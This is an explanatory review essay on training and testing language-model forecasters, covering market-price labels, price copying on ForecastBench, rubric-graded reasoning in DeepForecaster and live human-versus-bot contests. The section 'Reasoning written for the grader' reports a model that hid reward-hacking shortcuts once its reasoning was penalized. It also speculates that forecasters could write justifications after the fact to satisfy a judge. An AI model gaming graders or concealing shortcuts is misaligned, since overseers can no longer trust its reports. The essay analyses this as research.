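Amit Levy tried both kinds of label in an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. The first experiment used school arithmetic problems with known answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small Qwen model earned reward for getting close to the answer. A second copy trained on labels randomly set to 0 or 100, as if each problem were a forecasting question. If the answer was 60, the label had a 60% chance of being 100 and was otherwise 0. A third copy earned reward only for using the right format.

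After 512 problems, the copy with exact labels got about 75% right and the format-only copy about 67.5%. The coin-flip version averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs with different random seeds. In the first two runs, one coin-flip model scored closer to the copy with exact labels and the other closer to the format-only copy. Levy concludes that the noise usually did active harm. The advantage of exact labels is clear, but the harm is less certain, because 65% is only one standard deviation below the format-only result.

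The comparison may also put outcome-based training at a disadvantage. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets using the standard version of GRPO, which introduces a distortion by dividing by the spread of the rewards, and writes that this choice weakens the thesis's outcome-based results. The division doesn't cause this problem when the label is the exact answer, because the best response is then the same every time.

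Levy also trained models on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy attributes to noise. The division doesn't obviously explain this failure, since dividing usually makes forecasts too extreme. Turtel and colleagues showed that training on outcomes can work, at least with a larger model and thousands of questions.

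For the main experiment, Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, gave the models a short news summary for each, and treated the current price as the true probability. The reward was the expected log score from the section on theory, with the price in place of *q*. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Before training | After training |
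|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | |
| Always 50% | −0.69 | |

The last row follows from the formula, because a forecast of 50% earns −0.69 at any price. The untrained Qwen models did worse than that, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, did only slightly better. If the average price were 10%, a model that always answered 10% would score −0.33, about as well as the trained models. Without knowing how the best constant forecast scored, we can't tell how much the models learned about individual questions.

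Even a large improvement on this measure couldn't show that a model knows more than the market. Suppose the price is 60%, but the model has sound evidence for 80%. Reporting 80% scores −0.78 and repeating the price scores −0.67, so training favors repeating the price. If forecasts were scored on outcomes instead, reporting 80% would have the higher expected log score, −0.50 compared with −0.59.

The models also relied on bad summaries. One question was whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by July 11, 2025. The summary wrongly implied that it had, and the model's forecast was 100% when the market price was 0.6%. Some readers thought that later news had leaked into the test, because Levy had collected the summary after the deadline. The 2026 note explains that the price came from the same time as the summary, so traders had the same information.

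Four of the 512 summaries in the main experiment leaked the current price or a figure close to it. Levy calculates that these leaks could change the gap between two models by at most 0.04, averaged over all 512 questions. But Levy tested the models on only the last 128 questions, so the limit would be 0.16 if all four leaks fell there. That is still less than the trained models' lead of 0.2 to 0.3 over Claude, which read the same summaries.

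### Mixing prices with outcomes

Lee and colleagues argue that a model trained only on prices will struggle to surpass them. It could still beat some individual prices, because training on many of them smooths out their random errors. But it would also learn the errors that prices share, and training would not reward it for using evidence that traders have missed.

They therefore suggest using both labels. In the simplest mixture, a share *w* of the reward comes from the Brier score against the price *m* and the rest from the Brier score against the outcome. If the evidence supports *q*, the best report is

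$$p = (1-w)q + wm$$

If the outcome and the market price each make up half of the training target, a model whose evidence supports 80% should report 70% when the price is 60%. The mixture halves both the noise from the outcome and the bias from the price, but the model scores best by reporting its own estimate only if the price is right. Lee and colleagues propose a similar penalty for departing from the price, and they reduce it for markets with few participants.

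In 2024, Halawi and colleagues used a method that counts a forecast as correct if it is within 15 points of the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the price is 60%, a forecast from 60% to 75% is correct if the event happens, and one from 45% to 60% is correct if it doesn't. Used as a simple right-or-wrong reward, this method would encourage copying the price, because a forecast of exactly 60% is correct either way.

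A later price is a more promising label. Suppose a model's evidence supports 60%, and within a month news will move a well-calibrated price to either 90% or 30% with equal probability. The later price averages 60%, so scoring against it still rewards the honest forecast. Because it varies less than the outcome, detecting a 10-point error takes about 144 questions instead of 384. It is also available before the event resolves, which reduces the delay that slows training on outcomes. A model trained on later prices would still learn any bias in them.

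Developers can also show the model the price and score its forecast only on the outcome. The best forecast is then the probability given the price and all the model's other information, so a biased price does no harm if the model learns to correct for the bias. Lee and colleagues support their proposals with a simulation but did not train forecasters to compare them.

### Copying a price in plain view

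Models have an incentive to copy a visible market price because few can forecast as accurately without it. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models without access to live prices had Brier scores 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's at the same date. A model with no information to add to the price gets its best expected score by repeating it.

Some models copy the market price or stay close to it on ForecastBench, a live benchmark that includes questions from prediction markets and shows many forecasters the price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 led all models on these questions, and that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices shown. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The benchmark's organizers call copying the price a shortcut that reveals little about a model's abilities.

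In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how many forecasters beat the market price. For each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus averaged the difference between the entry's Brier score and the market's, then estimated the uncertainty by resampling the questions. After correction for multiple tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

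The test compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price that forecasters were shown, but the price in the prompts was ten days older. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. An entry that copied the older price would therefore trail by about 0.008 on average, and with enough questions it could count as one of the 442 losers. The organizers told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard for systems with tools, which can look it up.

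A separate count on the published leaderboard does use the older price, which is the one the entries were given. In that count, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than a forecaster who copied that price, a less lopsided result than the headline one.

The lack of a clear winner is weaker evidence, since confirming a small advantage can take hundreds of questions. Two forecasters came close. An AI system from the company Cassi beat the market by 0.022, and the median of a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) beat it by 0.017. Each lead is statistically significant when tested alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is justified because other people had named them beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity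 with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) singled out Cassi for its high rank on the same leaderboard, so Cassi's result still benefits from selection.

ForecastBench also ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. The typical Brier score, converted from the benchmark's index, was about 0.235 without the price and 0.102 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085. Models given the price usually gave it too little weight, and moving away from it made their forecasts less accurate.

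### Telling deference from conformity

Copying a market price is a fault only if the forecaster discards good evidence to do so. Subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's can't show whether that happened. If all forecasters answer the same questions, this subtracts the same number from each score and leaves their ranking unchanged.

A better measure is the accuracy gained by adding the forecast to the price. Let *B*ₓ and *B*ₘ be the Brier scores of the forecast and the price, and let *D* be the average squared distance between them. A mixture with weight *w* on the forecast has the Brier score

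$$wB_x + (1-w)B_m - w(1-w)D$$

so a small weight on the forecast helps whenever *B*ₓ − *B*ₘ is less than *D*. In other words, a forecast can be less accurate than the price and still improve it, if it differs from the price by enough.

For example, suppose the price is 60% on every question, but an unnoticed document shows that the true chance is 75% on half of them and 45% on the other half.

| Forecaster | Brier score alone | Best weight on the forecast | Brier score of the mixture |
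|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the price | 0.240 | any | 0.240 |
| Answers 75% or 45% at random | 0.263 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Reads the document but overreacts, answering 90% or 30% | 0.240 | 50% | 0.218 |
| Reads the document and answers 75% or 45% | 0.218 | 100% | 0.218 |

The copier and the overconfident reader have the same Brier score, but only the reader improves the price.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) applies this measure to a system that searches for news. On a set of heavily traded markets, the system had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. The best mixture of the two gave the system's forecast a third of the weight and scored 0.106 on questions left out of the fitting. If the system had copied the price, its own score would have improved, but the mixture would have lost its 0.005 improvement over the price alone. Combining a model's forecast with the price also improved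 predictions in *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which covers markets on the words that speakers will use.

Researchers can't tell from the gain alone why a model that copies the market price adds nothing, because ignoring the document produces the same gain as never having it. They can find out by asking the same model for two forecasts, one with the price hidden and one with it shown. If only the hidden-price forecast improves the price, the model discarded evidence to match the price. If neither forecast does, the model had little useful evidence to begin with.

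*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a group that builds forecasting systems, reports such a comparison on ForecastBench. The gain is the improvement in average log score when a fitted formula uses the model's forecast as well as the market price. Across 46 pairs of runs, the gain was 0.0008 when the models couldn't see the price and 0.0028 when they could. Adding a useless variable to a formula fitted on 256 questions produces a gain of about 0.002 by chance, so both gains are negligible, and by this test the models were justified in copying the price.

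The preprint's larger claim needs more caution. It estimates the gain at about 0.001 for models over two years and 0.09 for superforecasters. The human figure comes from one round, in which 23 people answered about 28 market questions each, too few for a reliable fit. The preprint also appears to use the older price as its reference, which had a Brier score of 0.131 on the questions the superforecasters answered, compared with 0.087 for their median forecast. Dominus gives the newer price a score of 0.100 on nearly the same questions, so anyone who looked it up could have gained most of the superforecasters' advantage. The result for models also can't be extended to systems that search widely, such as the one in *AIA Forecaster*.

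Leaving the price out of the prompt is not enough to hide it from such systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest rate decisions. According to its rationale for one forecast, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, presents this as a lack of judgment, but it could equally be sensible deference to the market. Telling the two apart would require blocking market sites and checking whether combining the system's forecast with the price still improved accuracy.

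Deferring to the market price can make sense for each forecaster but be harmful if everyone does it. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 argument that prices can't be perfectly informative when information is costly to gather, because if they were, nobody could profit from gathering it. If most traders relied on models that repeat the price, the price would reflect less new evidence and become a worse label for training the next model.

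## Grading the reasoning instead of the result

Scoring a forecast against outcomes or market prices evaluates only the final number, while process feedback evaluates the reasoning behind it. The idea comes from mathematics, where a grader can check each step of a solution.

### From arithmetic to forecasts

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers. Models rewarded only for final answers got about as many problems right and required less labeling, but made more mistakes in their reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) found that a reward model trained on people's judgments of each step picked out correct solutions to harder problems more reliably than one trained on final answers.

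A small recent experiment shows that good steps don't always make a good argument. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They rewarded one version for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution, another only for the right answer, and others for a mixture of the two. Before this training, the model got 33% of the problems right.

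| Reward | Right answers, 1,319 problems | Logically valid reasoning, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 54% | 40% |
| Steps only | 64% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61% | 60% |

The version rewarded for steps got the most answers right but had the least valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract gives the opposite impression. This version wrote long solutions that sometimes contradicted themselves. With only 45 problems, the gap between 22% and 40% could be partly chance.

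A forecast has no reference solution to compare with, but a grader can still check its facts and arithmetic. Chai and colleagues published a research run in which a model forecast whether Campbell's, the soup company, would report adjusted earnings of more than $0.39 a share. The model found that analysts expected $0.39 or $0.40 and had been lowering their estimates, and it gave a 34% chance. A grader can check those findings about the analysts, and can also check the arithmetic, which contains a slip. The model assumed that likely results were centered on $0.39, with a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3 cents. Since anything from $0.395 rounds up to $0.40, this implies a chance of about 42% or 43%, rather than 34%.

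But nobody can look up the right center. The model's notes give a range of $0.385 to $0.40, and moving the center across that range changes the answer from about 36% to about 57%. Choosing a point in the range is a forecast, and a judge who doesn't know the result has no better way to make it than the model does.

### How DeepForecaster earns its reward

Chai and colleagues built DeepForecaster on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and gave it a notebook. After each line of research, the model writes down its current probability, its evidence, what it has searched for and what remains to do. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the notebook. Each stretch of work between notebook entries gets its own grade.

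The judge, another language model called GLM-5.2, awards 0, 1 or 2 marks on each of 15 criteria, three for each of the five dimensions described in the first section. The criteria include whether the model treats several reports with a common origin as independent support and whether it considers the main competing scenario. The reward is the share of available marks, so 24 marks out of 30 earn 0.8. If the judge finds a serious violation, the reward is −1 regardless of the marks. These violations include fabricated facts, notebook entries that distort the evidence, and research about the wrong event or date.

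This penalty strongly deters fabrication if the judge usually detects it. Suppose a made-up statistic would raise a stretch's score from 0.5 to 0.8. If the judge catches it with probability *c*, the expected reward is 0.8 − 1.8*c*, so fabricating raises the expected reward only if *c* is below 1/6. However, the judge sees the raw sources only for the stretch it is grading. Under its instructions, it must accept the inherited notebook as valid input and must not treat missing earlier sources as a sign of fabrication. An invented fact that the judge misses once can therefore support every later step.

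The training had two stages, and neither used outcomes. In the first, GLM-5.2 removed research runs with fabricated facts or other serious errors, and the model then imitated 4,730 stretches of work on 1,646 questions. In the second, Chai and colleagues trained the model on 680 more questions with the rubric as the reward, once with PPO and once with GRPO. They also applied the rubric to the untrained model without the notebook, giving each complete run one grade.

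| Model | Brier score, ForecastBench | Brier score, Polymarket-Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Without notebook, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Without notebook, rubric training with PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Without notebook, rubric training with GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| With notebook, untrained | not tested | 0.193 |
| With notebook, after imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| With notebook, imitation and rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
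| With notebook, imitation and rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market price | not tested | 0.134 |

Polymarket-Sim is the group's own test, made up of Polymarket questions due to resolve the next day. Two of the scores on it, for the models with rubric training but no notebook, are calculated from their reported distance to the market.

The best version beat several much larger models. It also forecast better than its judge, which scored 0.174 on Polymarket-Sim when it did its own research without a notebook. A judge can apparently help a forecaster become better than the judge itself, perhaps because noticing a neglected deadline is easier than finding the evidence.

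### How much the results can bear

ForecastBench supplied 229 resolved questions and Polymarket-Sim supplied 126. If two versions of the model typically differ by 20 percentage points on fairly uncertain questions, the difference between their average Brier scores has a standard error of about 0.012 on ForecastBench and 0.016 on Polymarket-Sim. By that estimate, the improvement from 0.192 to 0.151 on ForecastBench is more than three standard errors, while the improvement from 0.162 to 0.147 on Polymarket-Sim is about one.

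These estimates probably understate the uncertainty because they treat the questions as independent. ForecastBench includes questions such as whether a French weather station will record a higher temperature on September 6 than on August 30, and a single warm week could settle many of those the same way.

Results also varied between the training runs. PPO produced the best model with the notebook and the worst without it. GRPO gave almost the same scores in both setups, which suggests that the notebook and the imitation stage added little to it. On FutureX, the third test, the share of correct answers on the easiest questions was 81.14% both after imitation and after rubric training with PPO. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much of this pattern is due to chance.

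Chai and colleagues didn't train the same model on the same questions with a proper scoring rule, so the improvement shows that rubric training can help, but not that it works better than outcome training. The studies in the section on resolved outcomes used other models and other questions, so they can't provide that comparison either.

Such a control would have been fairly easy to run. Many of the training questions resolved within three to seven days, so the researchers could have saved the model's work and scored it about a week later, much as Han and colleagues did with a delay of one day. Outcome training might well have worked poorly with so few questions. By the formula in the section on market prices, 680 outcomes are enough to detect a 10-point error in forecasts, but detecting a 5-point error takes about twice as many.

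Rubrics look better on calibration. DeepForecaster trained with PPO made 26 of its 126 Polymarket-Sim forecasts with over 90% confidence (a forecast of 5% counts as 95% confidence in a no), and all 26 were right. The original model was that confident about as often, so training hadn't simply made it more cautious. A forecaster that is right 90% of the time would get 26 in a row about once in 15 attempts, so the result doesn't show that the model is nearly perfect at this confidence level. It is still evidence that training with a judge who can't see the outcome doesn't necessarily make a model overconfident.

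### When a local grade points the right way

Chai and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for grading each stretch of work. Let *V*ₖ be the average final reward that the model can expect, given everything it has done before stretch *k*. The ideal grade for the stretch is the change in that expectation:

$$r_k^* = V_{k+1} - V_k$$

They prove that training on this grade pushes the model in the same direction on average as training on the final reward, but with less noise, because later luck doesn't affect the grade.

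The model in the section on theory has evidence that supports 60%, and one article would move its forecast to either 90% or 30%. Suppose it finds the article half the time, and the final reward is the negative Brier score. Before searching, its expected reward is −0.195, the average of −0.24 without the article and −0.15 with it. If it finds the article and moves to 90%, its expected reward rises to −0.09, so the ideal grade is +0.105. An outcome reward for the same work would be −0.01 nine times in ten and −0.81 one time in ten.

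To give the ideal grade, a judge would have to know how much each piece of research improves the expected Brier score. DeepForecaster's rubric weights its five dimensions equally and doesn't specify how much gain in accuracy each mark represents. Chai and colleagues describe the ideal grade as a theoretical target, so the theorem supports their actual rubric only if its marks come close to that target.

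They do allow for some error. Suppose the rubric's mistakes distort the training direction by at most *b*, and a single update has noise *σ*ₒ with outcome rewards and *σ*ᵣ with ideal grades. The rubric is then certain to give a more accurate update if *b* is less than *σ*ₒ − *σ*ᵣ. But developers average over many questions, which reduces the noise and leaves the distortion alone. With *n* independent samples, the condition becomes

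$$b < \frac{\sigma_o - \sigma_r}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so with 100 samples the guarantee tolerates only a tenth as much distortion. As with market prices, a biased grade is most useful when outcomes are scarce.

### What makes a rubric better than a rating

A rubric score is still a form of approval, and stating the criteria doesn't guarantee that the score tracks accuracy. Raters in the geopolitical tournament also had a checklist, but their ratings barely tracked accuracy. The composite score, which was fitted to past outcomes, tracked it somewhat better.

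Chai and colleagues don't report whether work with higher rubric scores led to more accurate forecasts. The closest evidence is the comparison in the first section, where flawed research runs did about as well as sound ones. Unless luck hid a real difference, that result counts against their method, since removing errors that don't affect accuracy wouldn't improve it.

DeepForecaster's judge has one clear advantage over the tournament's raters, because it can compare a claim with the search results that the model read. It is also instructed not to reward length. After rubric training, the model nonetheless wrote 16% more reasoning text under PPO and 26% more under GRPO. The extra text may reflect more careful thought, or the judge may reward length despite its instructions.

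The rubric can also reward a model for following the market. One criterion gives credit for anchoring a probability to a base rate, a breakdown into scenarios, or a market or consensus figure. In both cases that Chai and colleagues chose as examples of successful revision, the model looked at a market price. One question was whether anyone would say "Leprechaun" in a television episode. The model started at 4%, learned that a central character was half-leprechaun, found a high price on Polymarket and moved to 94%. The other question was whether Airbnb's stock would reach $188. The model moved from 98% to 45% after rereading the question's rules and seeing a market price that favored "no".

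Both revisions were improvements, and using the price was sensible. But some of DeepForecaster's progress may come from learning to find prices and rely on them. Testing it with market sites blocked would show how much of that progress remains.

Developers can also use outcomes to select the grading criteria. Echo, a forecasting system from the company UniPat AI, includes Automated Rubric Search, which according to ohsem.me extracts patterns of reasoning to use in grading, alongside agreement with outcomes. Chai and colleagues describe the resulting rubrics as specific to each domain. Machine Heart's *Echo* reports that the system beat leading language models and human traders on a forecasting leaderboard. But Echo includes its own evaluation engine, so the company appears to have designed both the test and the model. The leaderboard position also can't show how much the rubrics contributed.

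A developer who tries many rubrics may choose one that matched accuracy only by luck. If a developer tries 100 worthless rubrics on 100 resolved forecasts, the best will have a correlation of about 0.25 with accuracy by chance. That is higher than the composite's 0.23 in the tournament, which Karvetski and colleagues measured on a season they hadn't used to choose the weights. A selected rubric also needs testing on later questions. Writing a separate rubric for each question would be harder still. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls reliable rubrics of this kind difficult to construct, even for language-model tasks in general.

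### People who answer for their reasoning

Managers similarly choose whether to hold forecasters accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts or the quality of their reasoning. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested both in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be held accountable for accuracy, reasoning, both or neither.

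People held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning, and their lead grew over time. This would fit with outcomes providing noisy but unbiased feedback, though the study didn't test that explanation. Forecasters held accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing what they knew, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. Those held accountable for both were more accurate than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

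The experiment is useful to weigh against DeepForecaster because it compares the two kinds of feedback directly. But it is weaker evidence about training models, because a person can reflect on why a forecast failed, whereas PPO and GRPO only make high-scoring text more likely.

Models can also receive both kinds of feedback. Because a model can earn reward on yes-or-no questions without reasoning properly, Lee and colleagues suggest supplementing the outcome reward with auxiliary rewards and subquestions. The mixture matters, though. In Palandye and colleagues' experiment, a reward based 90% on the final answer and 10% on the steps led to 49% correct answers, fewer than a reward based on the final answer alone.

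Combining a rubric with a proper score can also remove the incentive to forecast honestly if the rubric grades the stated probability. Suppose half the reward is the share of 30 rubric marks earned and half is the negative Brier score. Each mark then adds 1/60 to the reward, while misstating a forecast by *d* lowers the expected reward by *d*²/2. A model would gain by shifting its forecast up to 18 percentage points from its real estimate to earn a single mark. If the rubric grades only the research and the proper score grades only the probability, the model still does best by reporting its real estimate.

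### Reasoning written for the grader

Rewarding a model's written reasoning can change what it writes without changing what it does. Google found this when a training penalty for reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

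The 61% refers to vocabulary, so it probably overstates the fall in openly discussed shortcuts. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features that indicate them did, the number the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. The penalty is the likely cause, because in a comparable run whose grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The 61% and 26% figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

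The size of the effect may vary between models. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when asked to, which might also make it easier for training to change only the text.

DeepForecaster's reward depends on written reasoning by design, so it could have the same problem. A model might learn to add a paragraph about the competing scenario after choosing its forecast, and the judge would give it credit for considering alternatives. Researchers could test for this by removing evidence that the model described as decisive and checking whether the forecast changes.

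The danger would grow if a developer penalized reliance on market prices to discourage it. The judge currently accepts prices as evidence, so DeepForecaster gains nothing by hiding that it used one. Under a penalty, a model could keep copying the price but cite a base rate as its justification, which would make the rationale look more independent without changing the forecast.

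## Forecasting systems in live tests

The AI forecasters that compete with people are usually systems in which software gives a language model search tools, collects several forecasts from it and corrects the result with a formula. Most run on general models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train them with preference tuning and many other methods.

### From search results to a probability

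To answer the tariff question from the first section, a typical system turns it into search queries, keeps recent, relevant articles, and has the model reason from them to a probability. It repeats this several times, because a single run may miss an article or use a poor base rate. If three runs give 60%, 70% and 80%, the system might average them to 70%, then adjust the result if such averages tend to be too close to 50% or too far from it.

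Halawi and colleagues built an influential early system of this kind in 2024. Their model wrote a few search queries in advance and couldn't search again after reading the results. They also trained a model to imitate forecasts that beat the crowd's forecast but stayed within 15 points of it (see the section on market prices).

This selection uses outcomes, but it doesn't have the same effect as training on a proper score. Suppose the crowd correctly forecasts 80%, and half the model's forecasts are 70% and half are 90%. The 90% forecasts beat the crowd when the event happens, which is 80% of the time, and the 70% forecasts beat it when the event doesn't happen. The selected forecasts therefore average 86%, and a model that imitates them becomes overconfident. The 15-point limit keeps this error from getting large but doesn't remove it.

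*AIA Forecaster* describes a more elaborate system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research the question separately, and each plans new searches based on what it has read. A supervisor agent looks for points where they disagree, such as a base rate, and runs its own searches to settle them. Its forecast replaces the average of the ten agents' forecasts only if the supervisor reports high confidence in the change. The table shows Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions.

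| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| One forecast, with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor, before recalibration | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten forecasts, recalibrated | 0.1076 |
| Median of superforecasters | 0.1110 |

The complete system also scored 0.1076, so it is unclear whether the supervisor improves the score once the forecasts have been recalibrated. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts and wrote a final one without being able to search scored 0.1168, worse than the simple average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

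### Do models hedge because of preference tuning?

The Bridgewater researchers say that language models hedge toward 50%, forecasting 60%, for example, when the true chance is 85%. They name reinforcement learning from human feedback as the likely source, although people expect training on human approval to cause the opposite problem, overconfidence. They did not test this explanation. They cite a general survey of the method and don't compare any model before and after it.

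The two published examples are also weak evidence. In one, OpenAI's o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the next month. The index did rise, but the model had found that it rises in about 61% of months, so 60% was close to what the evidence supported. In the other, the model forecast whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive another month. It cut its forecast from 98% to 97%, writing that it did so to hedge against unknowns. This was hedging, but if 98% was right, the change worsened the expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

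Better evidence of excessive caution comes from the correction, which improved the average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The system uses a form of Platt scaling, which raises the odds of the forecast to a power *a*:

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

The researchers set *a* to √3, or about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work, to avoid overfitting it to their own test. In the tariff example, the average of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising this to the power of √3 gives 4.34, which corresponds to a probability of 81%. Similarly, 30% becomes 19%, and 50% stays the same.

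If events that the system puts at 70% happen 85% of the time, the correction improves the expected Brier score from 0.150 to 0.129. If they happen 70% of the time, it worsens the score from 0.210 to 0.223. The correction helps only if the true frequency is above about 76%, halfway between the old forecast and the new one.

Even if the correction helps, preference tuning may not be the reason, because an average of honest forecasts can also be too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 70%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds, getting 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, and forecast 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is only 70%. Agents that run different searches are in a similar position, although they share much of their evidence.

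The human forecasts support this explanation. Superforecasters haven't been through preference tuning, yet the researchers found that a power of 1.72 would have improved their predictions the most, nearly the same power the researchers used for their own system. The best power for the system was 2.27, so models may hedge somewhat more than people do. But the extra hedging could come from any part of a model's training, or from how the ten agents divide up the evidence.

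Other developers worry that their bots' forecasts will be too extreme. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, reports that 38% of winning bot makers in a fall 2025 tournament capped their forecasts at a minimum and maximum. Among the winners, bots with capped forecasts tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48). A cap limits the penalty when a bot mistakes an open question for a settled one and gives a nearly certain forecast, an error that can be severely penalized under a log score.

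The link with capping may be a coincidence, since Metaculus examined many features of the bots. In its next survey it tested 33 features, and none was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. Capping is still compatible with the Bridgewater correction, because a system can be too cautious on most questions and badly overconfident on a few that it misinterprets.

The synthesis also reports that fitting a correction to past forecasts improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The improvement doesn't show whether the bots had been overconfident or underconfident, because a fitted correction can move forecasts toward or away from 50%. A calibration curve, which plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities, would show which. To learn about the model itself, researchers would need to draw the curve from single forecasts, before any averaging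 or correction.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Bridgewater system scored 0.1076 to the superforecasters' 0.1110, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15), and the test used past events. The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date, and removing the answers they flagged barely changed the score. Leaks invalidated a test of another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It scored 0.108 on questions from heavily traded prediction markets, apparently beating the market's 0.111, but 17% of its news queries had returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the questions.

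To rule out leaks, the researchers also ran a live test in August 2025 on 64 markets that soon closed. Their system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but 64 markets are too few to establish a difference between the two.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a much larger live test, ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and software generates the others from data series such as stock prices. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. In July, the institute announced that several systems had probably matched them on the whole benchmark. It also reported that Cassi's system now ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which require judgment about one-off events more often than the data questions do.

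A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall gave a p-value of 0.41, so a difference as large as the one observed could easily arise by chance. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Those three results are weaker evidence of parity, because a modest human lead could also produce them. The institute describes its results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

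The age of the human forecasts adds uncertainty that these p-values may not capture. The superforecasters answered questions in 2024 and the new systems answered later ones, so the institute must adjust for difficulty. As a simplified example, suppose the superforecasters scored 0.08 in 2024, when a reference forecaster scored 0.12. A new system scores 0.10 on later questions, where the same reference scores 0.14. Both beat the reference by 0.04, so they look equally good. But if the reference has become worse at forecasting since 2024, the later questions only appear harder, and the new system gets too much credit. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time.

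Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead, calls the 2024 forecasts a frozen baseline. It adds that the superforecasters rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although earlier research had found that teams beat individuals. It also objects to the choice of questions. For example, the question of whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record counts as a market question, even though climate data can settle it.

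These are fair criticisms of what the benchmark measures, but they don't show that superforecasters would beat language models today. Good Judgment reports that language models haven't equaled superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small. It also says superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a US interest rate cut in September 2025, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, so the forecast scored perfectly, but a forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.006 worse, and one correct prediction can't show whether the extra confidence was justified.

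The institute had listed the age of the human forecasts among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment expects the human forecasts from another single round to become outdated too, and would prefer a continuing contest in which people and models update their forecasts on questions from real decision makers.

### Professionals against bots

A series of Metaculus tournaments addresses some of these objections. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how ten professional forecasters and the best ten bots answered the same 99 questions in early 2026. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 didn't affect the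 selection.

It then combined each group's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability *b* and the professionals gave it *h*, the bots' score on the question was

$$100 \ln\frac{b}{h}$$

This score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores. The bots can't affect *h*, so they do best on average by forecasting honestly. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals did.

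| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
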